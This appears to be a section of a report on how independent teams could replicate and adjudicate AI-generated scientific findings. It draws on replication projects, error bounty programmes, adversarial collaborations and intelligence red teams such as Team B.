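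An adversarial replication team therefore has to choose its measure before it sees any data, and publish that choice. Otherwise, without misreporting any numbers, a team could embarrass an AI lab by picking the test that only 29% of papers passed, or the lab could defend itself by picking the one that 75% passed. In the gene example, the team might decide in advance that the claim holds if switching the gene off reduces the drug's effect by at least half as much as the AI system predicted. It would then grow enough cells to detect a reduction of that size. It should also say in advance which results it would treat as inconclusive, so that it doesn't later count a failed experiment as a refutation.

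Even a well-designed replication can't establish by itself whether a finding is true. Tyner and colleagues point out that a replication can fail because of bad luck or an unnoticed difference in the participants. It can also succeed because both studies have the same flaw. In the gene example, a second set of cell lines with the same proportion of leukaemias would show the same misleading correlation.

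### How often do analysts agree?

Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) ran SCORE's robustness checks, which they report in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave it to at least five analysts, along with the original data. Each analyst worked alone and chose how to test the claim. The 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses, of which 74% supported the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction.

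All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half agreed for 80. A hostile team that commissioned five reanalyses of each claim and published only the least favourable could therefore have cast doubt on 66 claims, while a producer that published only the most favourable could have defended at least 80. An adversarial team should therefore publish every reanalysis it runs and explain why it considers any of them better than the original analysis.

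Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the disagreements. Analysts who rated their statistical expertise higher were no more likely to match the original result, but this comparison is weak because most analysts rated themselves highly. The type of study seemed to matter more. Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with fewer than a third of those from observational studies, in which researchers measure things without changing them. The invented gene finding is a correlation in existing data, so it belongs with the observational studies.

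Aczel and colleagues may have overestimated or underestimated the disagreement. The analysts could read the original paper, which may have drawn them towards its methods. But some may have looked for a different answer, because scientists like to have something new to say. The project also left out any study whose original result had failed to reproduce, so its sample was probably sounder than the literature as a whole.

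### When the data are missing

For SCORE's reproduction study, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) started with a random sample of 600 papers. They looked for each paper's data online and asked its authors for it. They obtained data from authors for only 24% of the papers. The share was more than half in political science and about 3% in education.

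The team could test 143 papers. Of these, 54% reproduced precisely, and 74% reproduced at least approximately, which generally meant that each number came within 15% of the published one. According to the Center for Open Science, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately when the team had both the data and the code. When the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as census records, only 38% did. A failure with a rebuilt dataset may mean that the paper is wrong, or only that it didn't describe its steps fully enough for anyone to follow them.

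These results look much worse as a share of the whole sample. About 105 of the 600 papers, or 17.5%, reproduced at least approximately. Many of the others may be sound, but SCORE couldn't confirm it.

SCORE also found that a paper's result on one kind of check was only weakly related to its result on another, so a team can't safely skip the expensive experiment just because the producer's code reproduces the reported numbers.

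### The Institute for Replication

SCORE was a single project with a fixed sample. The Institute for Replication, founded by the economist Abel Brodeur, is a standing organisation. It has concentrated on economics and political science and has since expanded into psychology and public health. It is the closest working model for a permanent replication team, although it relies largely on volunteers.

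The institute finds replicators in two ways, according to Brodeur (2026). A board of editors recommends people, and the institute holds one-day "replication games" open to researchers from graduate students to professors. Participants work in small teams with others from their subfield. About three weeks before the event, each team chooses a paper from a shortlist of around five, reads it, and familiarizes itself with the data and code its authors have posted online.

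Matching people to papers matters because expertise is narrow even within economics. Brodeur told ZBW's *More than just copying* that he doesn't understand what researchers are doing in papers on time series, which are measurements repeated over time. He added that time series specialists might be uncomfortable checking a paper that used a different method. The organisers also screen papers for feasibility. *Replication Games*, a retrospective on one of these events, describes a list of influential papers whose data and code are available. Screening makes good use of a volunteer's day, but the results can't show how common errors are in papers whose authors share neither data nor code.

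The UK Reproducibility Network (UKRN) describes an event at which some teams couldn't get the data or code. Another team had the raw and cleaned data but no code showing how the raw data had been cleaned. One chart showed six data points, although the data listed seven.

Many teams keep working after the event and spend between 25 and 85 days on their paper. The average report is 19 pages long. About 8% of teams spend more than 100 days, typically because they have found a major coding error or another serious problem and have to go back and forth with the original authors. A team should allow for this when it sets deadlines, because the most important cases take the longest.

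In a presentation, Brodeur (2024) set out the institute's fixed procedure for dealing with authors. The chair reviews each report and sends it to the original authors, who may reply. The institute then publishes the report and any reply at the same time. The replicators may remain anonymous. Unlike with the anonymous audit of Saez and Zucman's papers, a known organisation has reviewed the report and the original authors have had a chance to answer it.

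About 95% of the authors whom Brodeur contacted replied. Of these, 54% gave feedback without a formal response, 24% wrote a formal response, and 22% sent a short note, such as to thank the replicators or explain that they couldn't respond. Disagreement remained for only 18% of the articles. Readers can judge some of the disputes for themselves because the institute lists both sides' papers on RePEc, an index of economics research. For example, the list includes a comment by Bertoli and Gazeaud on a study of migration and birth rates, followed by a response from the study's authors, Godlonton and Theoharides.

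The institute's first 110 reproductions succeeded more often than SCORE's. All the articles came from leading journals that require authors to share data and code, and more than 85% of the published claims reproduced. But *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2024) also reports coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. A claim can reproduce despite a coding error because rerunning the code gives the same wrong answer. To find the error, someone has to read the code and know what it was supposed to do.

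In the robustness checks, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same direction. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), the final version of the study, adds that more experienced teams found lower levels of robustness. Experienced teams may be better at spotting real weaknesses, in which case beginners would pass too many bad findings. They may also be better at thinking of ways to make a result disappear, and would then reject too many good ones. Seeded errors would help to distinguish these explanations, because the organisers would know in advance which results were faulty. The institute has also compared human teams with teams that used or followed AI. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* that the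 work still needs substantial human involvement.

### What transfers to AI-generated findings?

The success rates from these projects don't transfer to AI-generated findings. SCORE tested published work by people, nearly all of it from before modern AI systems existed, and its 49% replication rate for social science gives no reliable estimate for an AI system's claims about cancer cells. The rate is even less informative about mathematics, where a proof's correctness doesn't depend on sampling.

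The procedures transfer much better. Whether a person or a machine did the original research, a team could draw findings at random, have outsiders review its plan, set its measure of success in advance and publish its report alongside the producer's reply. SCORE's way of involving the original authors seems especially useful. An AI lab may know things about its result that the team doesn't, and it is better for the lab to object to a test before the results are in. But an independent editor managed SCORE's reviews, so the original authors could criticise a plan but not veto it, and an AI lab should have the same role.

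The biggest doubt is whether companies would cooperate with a replication team. Economists contacted by the Institute for Replication have a reputation among colleagues to protect and usually work in a field whose leading journals require data sharing. A company about to raise money on the strength of a discovery has more to lose from an unfavourable report, and it may have lawyers and trade secrets. Nobody has tested whether such a company would respond as readily as the economists did. The cancer project shows that non-cooperation can stop a replication even without a commercial motive.

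If withholding files lets a producer avoid a bad verdict, the findings that reach the team will look better than the rest. The team could reduce this incentive by choosing its sample before requesting any files, as SCORE's reproduction study did, and then publishing the whole list. A reader would see, for example, that the team had confirmed twelve of a company's findings, refuted three and been unable to test twenty-five because the company wouldn't share its data.

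In one respect, AI-generated findings could be easier to check than human ones, because an AI system can save its code and every intermediate result as it works, while human authors lose files, change jobs and forget how they cleaned a dataset. The producer still has to hand over those records, and the replication team has to confirm that they are genuine. For a claim that depends on lab work, the team would also need the cells, the reagents and a full account of what people did in the laboratory, which the cancer project often couldn't get.

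Large replication projects can also be slow. SCORE took about seven years to report on papers that were already between one and ten years old when it began. AI labs replace their models within months, so a similar project would probably report on a system that nobody used any more. Checking the finding itself would still be useful, since doctors might rely on a link between a gene and a drug long after the company had retired the model that proposed it. A team that also wanted to influence how much people trust current models would have to work more like the Institute for Replication, publishing each report as soon as the producer had a fair chance to reply.

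## Does paying people to find faults work, and who settles the disputes?

Software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws in their products, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. Google awarded $10 million this way in 2023. The University of Bern's ERROR programme applies the idea to published research. It offers some evidence, though little so far, on whether money could attract the kind of checkers that the Institute for Replication mostly recruits as volunteers. By July 2025, almost a year and a half after it started, ERROR had published four of about 100 planned reviews, and one of the four had found a major error.

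### How ERROR works

ERROR, led by the psychologist Malte Elson, has 250,000 Swiss francs from the university to spend between February 2024 and January 2028. Elson (2024) made the financial case for it in *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers*, arguing that a single doctoral student who builds on a false result costs a six-figure sum in salary alone.

Elson's team picks highly cited psychology papers and asks the authors for permission to check them. If they agree, a paid reviewer looks for mistakes in the code, the statistics, the citations and the conclusions. A "recommender" from ERROR's staff or advisory board then weighs the reviewer's report against the authors' reply and decides how serious the errors are, which determines the payment. Recommenders receive no bounty. ERROR publishes the reports with the reviewers' names.

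Nature Careers' *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes paying reviewers up to 1,000 francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* (2024) reports that a reviewer who finds nothing gets US$285, one who finds significant errors gets more than $1,000, and a recommendation to retract the paper adds $2,835. Authors get 250 francs for supplying files and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

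ERROR has lost most of its sample by asking authors for consent. By August 2024 it had selected 134 papers but obtained consent for only 17, according to Nature Careers. Few authors answered the emails. Elson defends the rule in *The ERROR project*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, on the grounds that data and code often aren't available otherwise and that researchers have to be willing to tolerate the project. But authors who suspect a problem in their work have a reason not to reply. The first author to take part, Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa, had been at college with Elson and helped to choose the paper. A team checking AI-generated findings should ask a producer for files, but it shouldn't need permission to examine the producer's public claims.

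### What the reviews found

Wessel's paper was about experiments on how people stop themselves from acting, and part of it was a literature review. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, rechecked 10% of the papers in that review. He found a coding mistake in one figure, some overlooked papers and some miscopied values, none of which affected the results, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. Wessel then had his trainees recheck everything, and they found more mistakes but also made new ones. Using a simulation he wrote, Wessel estimated a 96% chance that his dataset still contained at least one error. A verdict of "minor errors" therefore doesn't guarantee that every error was found, and a team should always say how much of the material it examined.

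The major error was in a 2018 study by Hehman and colleagues on race and police killings. Its abstract said that only the implicit prejudices and stereotypes of White residents were associated with disproportionate killings of Black people, once demographic factors were taken into account. The study measured disproportion by subtracting one percentage from another. Suppose that Black people make up 5% of residents and 10% of those killed in one region, and 20% and 40% in another. They are overrepresented twofold in both, but subtraction gives gaps of 5 and 20 percentage points. According to *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)*, the link with racial prejudice was no longer significant in a model that adjusted for population more effectively, although a link with stereotypes about weapons remained. Reproducing the original analysis would not have revealed the error, because it lay in the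 choice of model.

Other reports were milder. *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)*, on a study that used machine learning to predict romantic attraction, lists only minor errors and recommends no correction.

ERROR can't enforce its rulings. It recommended that Hehman and colleagues seek a correction from their journal. In Wessel's case, the journal's editor decided that no correction was needed.

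Nobody has compared paid and unpaid reviewers on the same papers, so it isn't clear how much the money helps. In *Bug Bounty Program*, Arslan recalls posting an anonymous form for reporting errors in his own work. He received one submission, which led to a published erratum. He then offered money, and later co-founded ERROR. ERROR's slow progress suggests that money isn't the main constraint. It needed to publish a review every two weeks to reach 100 papers, but managed about one every four months, held back by authors who didn't reply and a shortage of suitable reviewers. Its founders also hoped to learn whether error detection pays for itself, but *ERЯOR*, a 2026 talk by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, still lists that as something to estimate.

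### What would a reviewer earn?

Suppose ERROR's rates applied to the invented paper on the gene and the drug. A reviewer spends 30 hours checking the data and code and finds nothing wrong. If she stops, she earns $285, or $9.50 an hour. But she suspects that the leukaemias explain the link, and testing this properly would take another 20 hours. If she is right and the recommender advises retraction, she earns about $3,835, a gain of $3,550. If she thinks her chance of being right is one in four, the extra work is worth about $44 an hour on average. If the chance is one in fifty, it is worth $3.55 an hour. The bonus gives her a good reason to pursue a strong suspicion, but hardly any reason to verify work that looks sound.

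Suppose she finds three miscopied numbers that don't affect the conclusion. If she can persuade the recommender that they are significant, she earns at least $715 more than for finding nothing, so she has a reason to exaggerate them. ERROR discourages this by publishing her report under her name. She might instead stop looking after finding a few typos, since she may one day need a job from the authors. They keep their bonus when the errors are minor, so nobody has much reason to argue.

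A flat scale also makes difficult papers unattractive. If a paper takes 100 hours to check, a clean result pays $2.85 an hour. Reviewers who can choose will prefer short or obviously sloppy papers, and few will volunteer for a paper like OpenAI's 166-page proof on the Navier–Stokes equations.

The programme's budget creates another conflict of interest. It comes to 2,500 francs per planned review, including any staff costs, and one recommended retraction would cost more than that. A recommender worried about the budget would have a reason to call an error minor, even without a personal bounty. The ruling on Hehman's paper suggests that ERROR is willing to announce major errors, but a larger programme should keep the arbiter's decisions separate from the programme's finances.

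### Could better payment rules help?

One remedy is to pay reviewers as much for a well-documented pass as for a refutation. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, comes close. Its *For prospective evaluators* offers $100 to $300 plus a $100 bonus for promptness, with no reward for finding faults. This gives reviewers no financial reason to exaggerate faults or to search hard for them, and the bonus for speed may make them even less thorough. To earn the full fee for a pass, a reviewer should therefore have to list every test she ran, say what result would have counted against the claim, and hand over her code. The team could also plant errors in some of her assignments. If she misses most of them, her passes are weak evidence. Paying by the hour, up to a limit agreed after a first look at the material, would mean reviewers lose less money by taking on findings that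 are hard to check.

Another remedy is to charge reviewers for false alarms. If a confirmed error earns $1,000 and a false alarm costs nothing, reviewers can profit by reporting every suspicion. If a false alarm costs $1,000, they can expect to profit only from objections that are more likely right than wrong. If it costs $3,000, they need to be more than 75% sure. That would be too strict for many findings, since a doctor would want to hear about a 40% chance that a drug study is wrong. A penalty could also make reviewers defend their mistakes. The reviewers who raised the false alarm about OpenAI's August document might have been slower to withdraw it if doing so had cost them $3,000.

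A team could instead let reviewers submit doubts, labelled as such, for no bonus or penalty, and withhold money only for claimed errors that reviewers presented as established without doing the obvious checks. It would have to apply this rule firmly. Joshua Rogers, who handled Opera Software's bug bounty for two years, describes an employee of the bounty platform Bugcrowd who agreed that a report was completely wrong but wanted the company to pay anyway, so that the reporter would try harder next time. This is only one anecdote, and nobody seems to have tested either remedy on scientific reviewers.

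### The Red Team Challenge of 2020

Some psychologists had already tried paying critics before publication. In the Red Team Challenge of 2020, Nicholas Coles, Leo Tiokhin, Daniël Lakens and colleagues recruited five scientists with different specialities to attack an unpublished study of Coles's. The organisers paid the critics a small stipend and offered more for finding critical problems. The critics filed about a hundred reports, and Arslan, the neutral arbiter, judged only a minority to be critical.

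Paid critics can find serious problems in a study that its authors thought was nearly ready, but someone then has to separate those problems from a much larger number of small ones. The challenge covered only one study and didn't compare paid criticism with ordinary peer review, and nobody knows how many problems the critics missed. Coles had also asked for the criticism while he could still change the paper. Criticism is much less comfortable for an AI lab that has already announced a breakthrough.

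### Agreeing on the test beforehand

In an *adversarial collaboration*, a term popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people who disagree design a test together and commit to it before seeing the results. One case is a dispute from the 1980s about whether people work harder towards goals they helped set. Gary Latham's experiments suggested that taking part made little difference, and Miriam Erez's suggested that it mattered a lot. They ran a series of joint experiments, with Edwin Locke, a colleague both trusted, as mediator, and published them in 1988. Much of the disagreement came from the instructions, because Latham's experimenters had given people reasons for their assigned goals, while Erez's had only stated the goals. A conventional replication by either side would probably have repeated that side's own result.

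Opponents who agree on a test may still disagree about what it showed. In a 2025 paper in Nature, the Cogitate Consortium tested two rival theories of consciousness on 256 people. Leading supporters of each theory had agreed in advance on what it predicted, and researchers with no stake in either ran the experiments. Some of each theory's predictions failed, yet neither camp gave up its theory. The test was still useful to everyone else, who could compare each side's predictions with the results.

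An AI lab and a replication team could do the same with the gene finding. Each would write down how much it expected the drug's effect to fall when the gene is off, and what result would change its mind. The lab could drag out the negotiations until people lost interest in the finding, so there should be a deadline, after which the team registers its own plan and publishes the lab's objections next to it.

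### When a failed replication can be blamed on the replicator

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had used large aluminium bars to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing, but Weber could reply that their detectors weren't good enough. The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed many of the physicists, saw that the problem was circular. Physicists had to test a detector by seeing whether it picked up gravitational waves, but they needed a working detector to know whether any waves were strong enough to pick up. In his book *Changing Order* (1985), Collins called this the *experimenter's regress* and argued that the experiments alone couldn't have ended the dispute.

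The regress arises only when nobody knows the right answer. Collins had also studied groups trying to build a new type of laser. None of them succeeded from written instructions alone, so skill mattered a great deal there too. But people could tell whether a laser worked by whether it burned things, so nobody could blame a failed laser on the critics.

An AI-generated finding is often more like the gravitational waves case. Suppose the replication team switches the gene off, adds the drug and sees no difference. The AI lab may say the gene wasn't fully off, the cells were too old or the dose was wrong, and it may be right.

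An agreed protocol deals with the excuses that people can foresee. The two sides could agree in advance on the dose, the age of the cells, and a requirement that the gene's activity fall by at least 90%. If the experiment meets these conditions, the lab can't blame them for the result. It may raise new objections, but readers will know that it raised them after the result went against it.

Calibration on known results addresses the suspicion that the team is incompetent. In the same experiment, the team could switch off a different gene that is already known to change how cells respond to another drug. If the known effect shows up and the claimed one doesn't, incompetence is a poor explanation. Weber's critics similarly fed pulses of energy into their detectors to check that they could find them. Collins fairly objected that an artificial pulse may not resemble a real wave, but the critics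 had other evidence too. Weber had reported simultaneous signals in his own detector and another group's, but the two recordings had been made about four hours apart. The physicist and historian Allan Franklin argued in 1994 that such evidence gave physicists good reasons to reject Weber's claim. Franklin seems right about this case, since a method that finds simultaneous signals in recordings made hours apart must be finding them in noise.

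Later gravitational-wave researchers tested themselves as well as their instruments. In 2010 a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly added a fake signal to the data. Their colleagues found it and drafted a paper before learning in 2011 that the signal wasn't real. A replication team could test itself the same way with seeded errors and publish its score before ruling on anyone else's work.

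If the two sides still disagree, a third bench laboratory can repeat the experiment with coded samples of both sides' cells. If the effect appears only in the producer's cells, the two sets of cells probably differ. If it appears in neither, the producer's technique or equipment is the more likely explanation. Finding the cause can take patience even when both sides are cooperating. Mina Bissell's group in Berkeley and Kornelia Polyak's in Boston wanted to collaborate on breast tissue but kept getting different results from what they thought was the same method. They reported in 2014 that they had to work side by side to discover that one group had been stirring the tissue vigorously while the other had been rocking it gently.

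These methods work less well when the claimed effect is small and unlike anything already known, because no known result is close enough to calibrate on. They also fail if only the producer has the materials or the skill. Disputes can be hard to settle in mathematics too. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki released a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a serious gap in 2018, and Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. A formal proof would largely end a dispute like this, since people would only have to agree that the formal statement was the right one. That is a good reason to ask for a Lean version of any AI-generated proof that specialists can't follow.

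### Who should rule?

ERROR has its own people rule on severity, which seems reasonable for a psychology paper whose authors agreed to take part. An AI lab would have more reason to distrust an arbiter employed by the team accusing it of a mistake, and the public would have reason to distrust one picked by the lab. A standard solution in commercial arbitration is for each side to name one arbitrator and for those two to choose a third. All three should receive the same fee whatever they decide, and none should have worked for the lab or hope to.

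The arbitrators should decide whether there is an error and, if so, whether the advertised claim still holds. They should not rule on whether anyone was careless or dishonest, which is harder to establish and would make the producer much less willing to cooperate. The producer needs a fixed time to reply. The Unjournal's *Evaluation ('refereeing')* gives authors two weeks before an evaluation goes online, which might be enough for a coding error but not for a dispute about an experiment. If the arbitrators disagree, they should publish the dissent. They should also be free to rule that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Nobody has tried this combination of rules on an AI-generated finding.

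### Can critics be sued?

In June 2023 Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, who write the blog Data Colada, published four posts arguing that papers co-written by Francesca Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School, contained fraudulent data. Gino denied this. In August she sued the three bloggers and Harvard for at least $25 million, alleging defamation among other things. A federal judge dismissed all the claims against the bloggers in September 2024. He treated their conclusions as opinions based on evidence they had shown their readers, and American law protects such opinions. Part of Gino's case against Harvard went ahead. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025.

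The bloggers won after 13 months, and supporters raised several hundred thousand dollars for their defence. A reviewer who earns $285 for a clean report, or even $3,835 for a damning one, can't take on that risk alone. Many of the best-qualified reviewers are doctoral students or postdocs, who might also harm their careers by criticising senior researchers, according to Nature Careers. A replication team should therefore insure its members and promise in writing to pay their legal costs. It could let junior members stay anonymous in public, as The Unjournal does, provided the team takes responsibility for the report.

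How a team writes its reports also affects the risk. Saying a dataset contains duplicated rows is safer than saying someone invented them. Publishing the data and code also lets readers judge for themselves, which helped the bloggers in court. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 protects peer-reviewed statements in scientific journals unless the author acted with malice. This protection is another reason to give replication centres their own journals, as Furnas and colleagues suggested, provided independent reviewers read the reports before publication.

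If a checker signs a confidentiality agreement to see an AI lab's logs, the lab could sue for breach of contract even when the checker's report is entirely true. The team should sign only if the agreement allows it to publish its conclusions and supporting evidence without the lab's approval.

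## What do red teams in intelligence and forecasting show?

Intelligence agencies have paid people to argue against their own analysts for half a century. Some of these red teams had the same data as the analysts and could question them face to face, which outside critics of an AI lab can rarely do. One of these teams is also the best-known example of critics chosen for what they already believed.

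### Team B

In the 1970s the US intelligence agencies wrote a yearly National Intelligence Estimate, a joint report for senior officials, on Soviet nuclear forces. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of business executives, retired officers and other public figures, thought these estimates played down the Soviet build-up. It wanted outsiders to study the same data and see whether they reached a different conclusion. William Colby, who ran the CIA, resisted, even though he had proposed his own system for challenging analysts' assumptions after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, as Marchio recounts in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*. Nothing came of Colby's proposal, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to the board's experiment in 1976.

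The experiment had three outside teams. Two studied technical questions about Soviet missile accuracy and air defences. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied what Soviet leaders were trying to achieve, and is the team people usually mean by "Team B".

Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, writes that he took two members from a list the CIA gave him and proposed the others himself. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) reports that members of the advisory board also took an active part in the selection. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that its members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task was also one-sided, because they had to determine whether there was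 a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates indicated, and no team had to look for a good case that they were less ambitious.

Team B worked from the same raw data as the agencies' analysts, though its members had to read the most sensitive documents at CIA headquarters. They could also ask for more material and arrange to talk to officials, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). But they had only twelve weeks, which they called insufficient in their report. They presented their findings to Bush and the advisory board.

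The report concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking nuclear superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. When the two sides met in November 1976, the CIA sent young analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to argue against generals, professors and senior officials. Pipes recalls one analyst sitting with his mouth open, unable to answer a question.

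Team B won that debate, but it was wrong about a great deal. Raymond Garthoff reviewed its claims decades later in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* and concluded that virtually all of its criticisms of the official estimate had proved mistaken. Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the real number was 235. It expected a mobile anti-missile system that never appeared. It also found no evidence that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and treated that as ominous. Garthoff wasn't a neutral judge, because he had worked on CIA estimates and arms negotiations and Team B's members had attacked both, but the bomber count doesn't depend on his opinion.

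Team B's defenders reply that the official estimates had erred badly in the other direction by underestimating Soviet forces. In 1964 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, and it had 1,371. Even the Air Force, which dissented because it thought the forecast too low, expected no more than 900. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that it was reasonable to pick people who disagreed with the estimates if the aim was to find out why they had been so misleading. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the Senate committee had judged the procedure without asking which side was right, even though an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) maintains that some of the analytical faults Team B named still harm American intelligence. A post on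 Arms Control Wonk (2012) takes a middle position, arguing that the CIA underestimated Soviet programmes in the 1970s and overestimated the threat in the 1980s, and that Team B marked the turning point.

Moynihan was partly right. People who disagree with a conclusion will search harder for its weak points, and a good argument is still good when a biased person makes it. But a team's overall verdict is very weak evidence if the organisers chose the members for their opinions. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the invented gene finding is wrong, and a team of committed sceptics would reject it 95% of the time if it was wrong and 80% of the time if it was right. The team's rejection should raise the reader's estimate only to 54%. If an even-handed team would reject 80% of wrong findings and 20% of right ones, its rejection should raise the estimate to 80%. The reader could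 still check the sceptics' arguments one by one, but most readers need a team because they can't do this themselves.

The Senate committee thought the two technical teams had done better. Both sides conceded points, and the committee called the results constructive, while the argument over Soviet objectives settled little. The committee did not assess whether the technical teams were right. Still, the difference isn't surprising, because new measurements can change someone's mind about a missile's accuracy, but almost any Soviet action could be made to fit either view of Soviet intentions. A replication team should likewise get questions such as whether the gene still predicts the drug's effect among leukaemias alone, not whether an AI lab's research can be trusted.

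Secrecy made the problems with Team B worse. People leaked its conclusions to the press while the report stayed classified, so newspapers and politicians argued for months about a document that hardly any of them had read. The two sides still disagree about Team B's influence. Pipes says the agencies adopted his team's position in all essentials within a month of the November meeting. Garthoff says the direct effect was small and that later changes to the estimates came from new evidence. If a replication team and a producer both published their drafts and corrections, outsiders could see who had persuaded whom.

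### Israel's devil's advocates

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose military intelligence directorate, Aman, had thought war unlikely. After an official inquiry, Aman created a department in 1974 to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches, according to Al Majalla. People call it Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is true." The unit has survived for five decades, unlike Team B, which broke up after a few months.

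Aman itself staffs the unit, whose influence depends heavily on Aman's chief. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 book on the unit by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, reports that the critics were most effective when the chief trusted their head. They work with Aman's own intelligence, but they are few and the material is vast, so they sometimes criticise analysts without knowing everything the analysts said or did. A more basic difficulty, according to the book, is that analysts often state their conclusions so vaguely, or mix so many together, that the critics can't tell what to attack. The criticism also strains relations between colleagues, and the book recommends combining confrontation with ordinary discussion. Attempts to set up similar units in Mossad and Shin Bet, Israel's other main intelligence services, largely failed.

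On 21 and 26 September 2023, the unit's head wrote to senior military and political decision-makers, challenging the widespread belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He made the same case at two meetings that month, one chaired by the head of military intelligence. Hamas attacked on 7 October. This account of his warnings comes from a letter he wrote that December, which an Israeli television channel obtained and The Times of Israel summarised in *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*.

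He was right about what mattered most, but he wrote the letter after the attack, and by his own account he had warned of a confrontation "soon" without saying when or how it would begin. Nobody has published a list of the unit's other warnings. A unit whose job is to contradict reassuring assessments will eventually be right about one of them, so to judge its record, outsiders would need to know how many of its alarms were false.

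The warnings didn't change the army's assessment. A former head of the unit argues in The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* that a strategic warning must rest on many sources, not a few selected raw reports. That may explain why decision-makers dismissed the tactical reports, but the unit's notes reached all the key decision-makers and still had no effect. Critics inside an organisation can do little if its leaders read their work and change nothing. A replication team that publishes its reports has other readers, such as doctors and journal editors, who can act even if the producer doesn't.

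The book argues that the unit should be judged by whether it encourages competition between interpretations, not by whether its assessments come true. That standard is reasonable for a unit that often can't find out who was right, but it would be far too lenient for a replication team, which could prompt many debates while being wrong about every finding.

### The CIA's Red Cell

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, set up the Red Cell immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* (2015) describes how senior managers handpicked a small group, mostly CIA analysts, and told them to raise possibilities that others were missing. Members worked within the agency's analytical branch, had access to classified intelligence, and sent short memos to senior officials.

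The Red Cell's record is almost entirely secret. WikiLeaks published two of its memos in 2010. One suggested ways to keep the French and German public from turning against the war in Afghanistan. The other considered what might happen if foreign governments came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Neither contained a prediction that could clearly fail, so it would be hard to work out how often the Red Cell was right even if every memo were public. The Red Cell may well have made officials think more carefully, but its record offers no evidence that a red team reduces errors.

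### Do critics have to mean what they say?

The intelligence cases don't show what would have happened without the critics. Psychologists have run experiments comparing groups with and without critics, but mostly with students discussing made-up problems.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared real dissent with role-played dissent in two papers published in 2001. In one study, some groups faced a person who sincerely held a minority view, and others faced a devil's advocate, someone openly assigned to argue for that view. The researchers tried three versions of the devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of the three. In the other study, hearing a devil's advocate led people to generate more arguments for what they already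 believed.

The devil's advocate did worse even when everyone knew that she agreed with what she said. Perhaps people take an argument less seriously when they can tell themselves that the speaker is only doing her job. Members of a replication team are also doing their job, so an AI lab could dismiss them in the same way. But Nemeth's experiments measured how people thought, and more original thinking doesn't necessarily lead to more correct answers.

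Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on business-style decisions seems more favourable to devil's advocates. Groups that heard a critique of a plan generally made better decisions than groups that received only an expert's recommendation. The two sets of results are compatible, because Schwenk compared devil's advocates with no organised criticism, while Nemeth compared them with people who really disagreed. Assigned criticism is better than none, and sincere criticism is probably better still. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups that used structured conflict produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but their members were less satisfied and less keen to keep working together.

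Sincere sceptics are better critics, but a team made up only of sceptics would have the same problem as Team B. The best solution is probably to have specialists who doubt a finding design the attack on it, specialists who believe it defend it, and people who weren't chosen for their opinion decide the verdict. The organisers of the psychologists' Red Team Challenge recruited critics by speciality, which is a sensible default when nobody yet has a view on the finding.

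Intelligence agencies have also tried to make individual analysts more critical of their own ideas. In the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a method devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, an analyst makes a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. She marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. For the gene finding, the explanations might be that the gene affects the drug, that leukaemias produce the link, and that the link is a fluke. The original correlation fits all three, so it doesn't help her choose between them. The lack of any link when leukaemias are analysed on their own counts against the first explanation.

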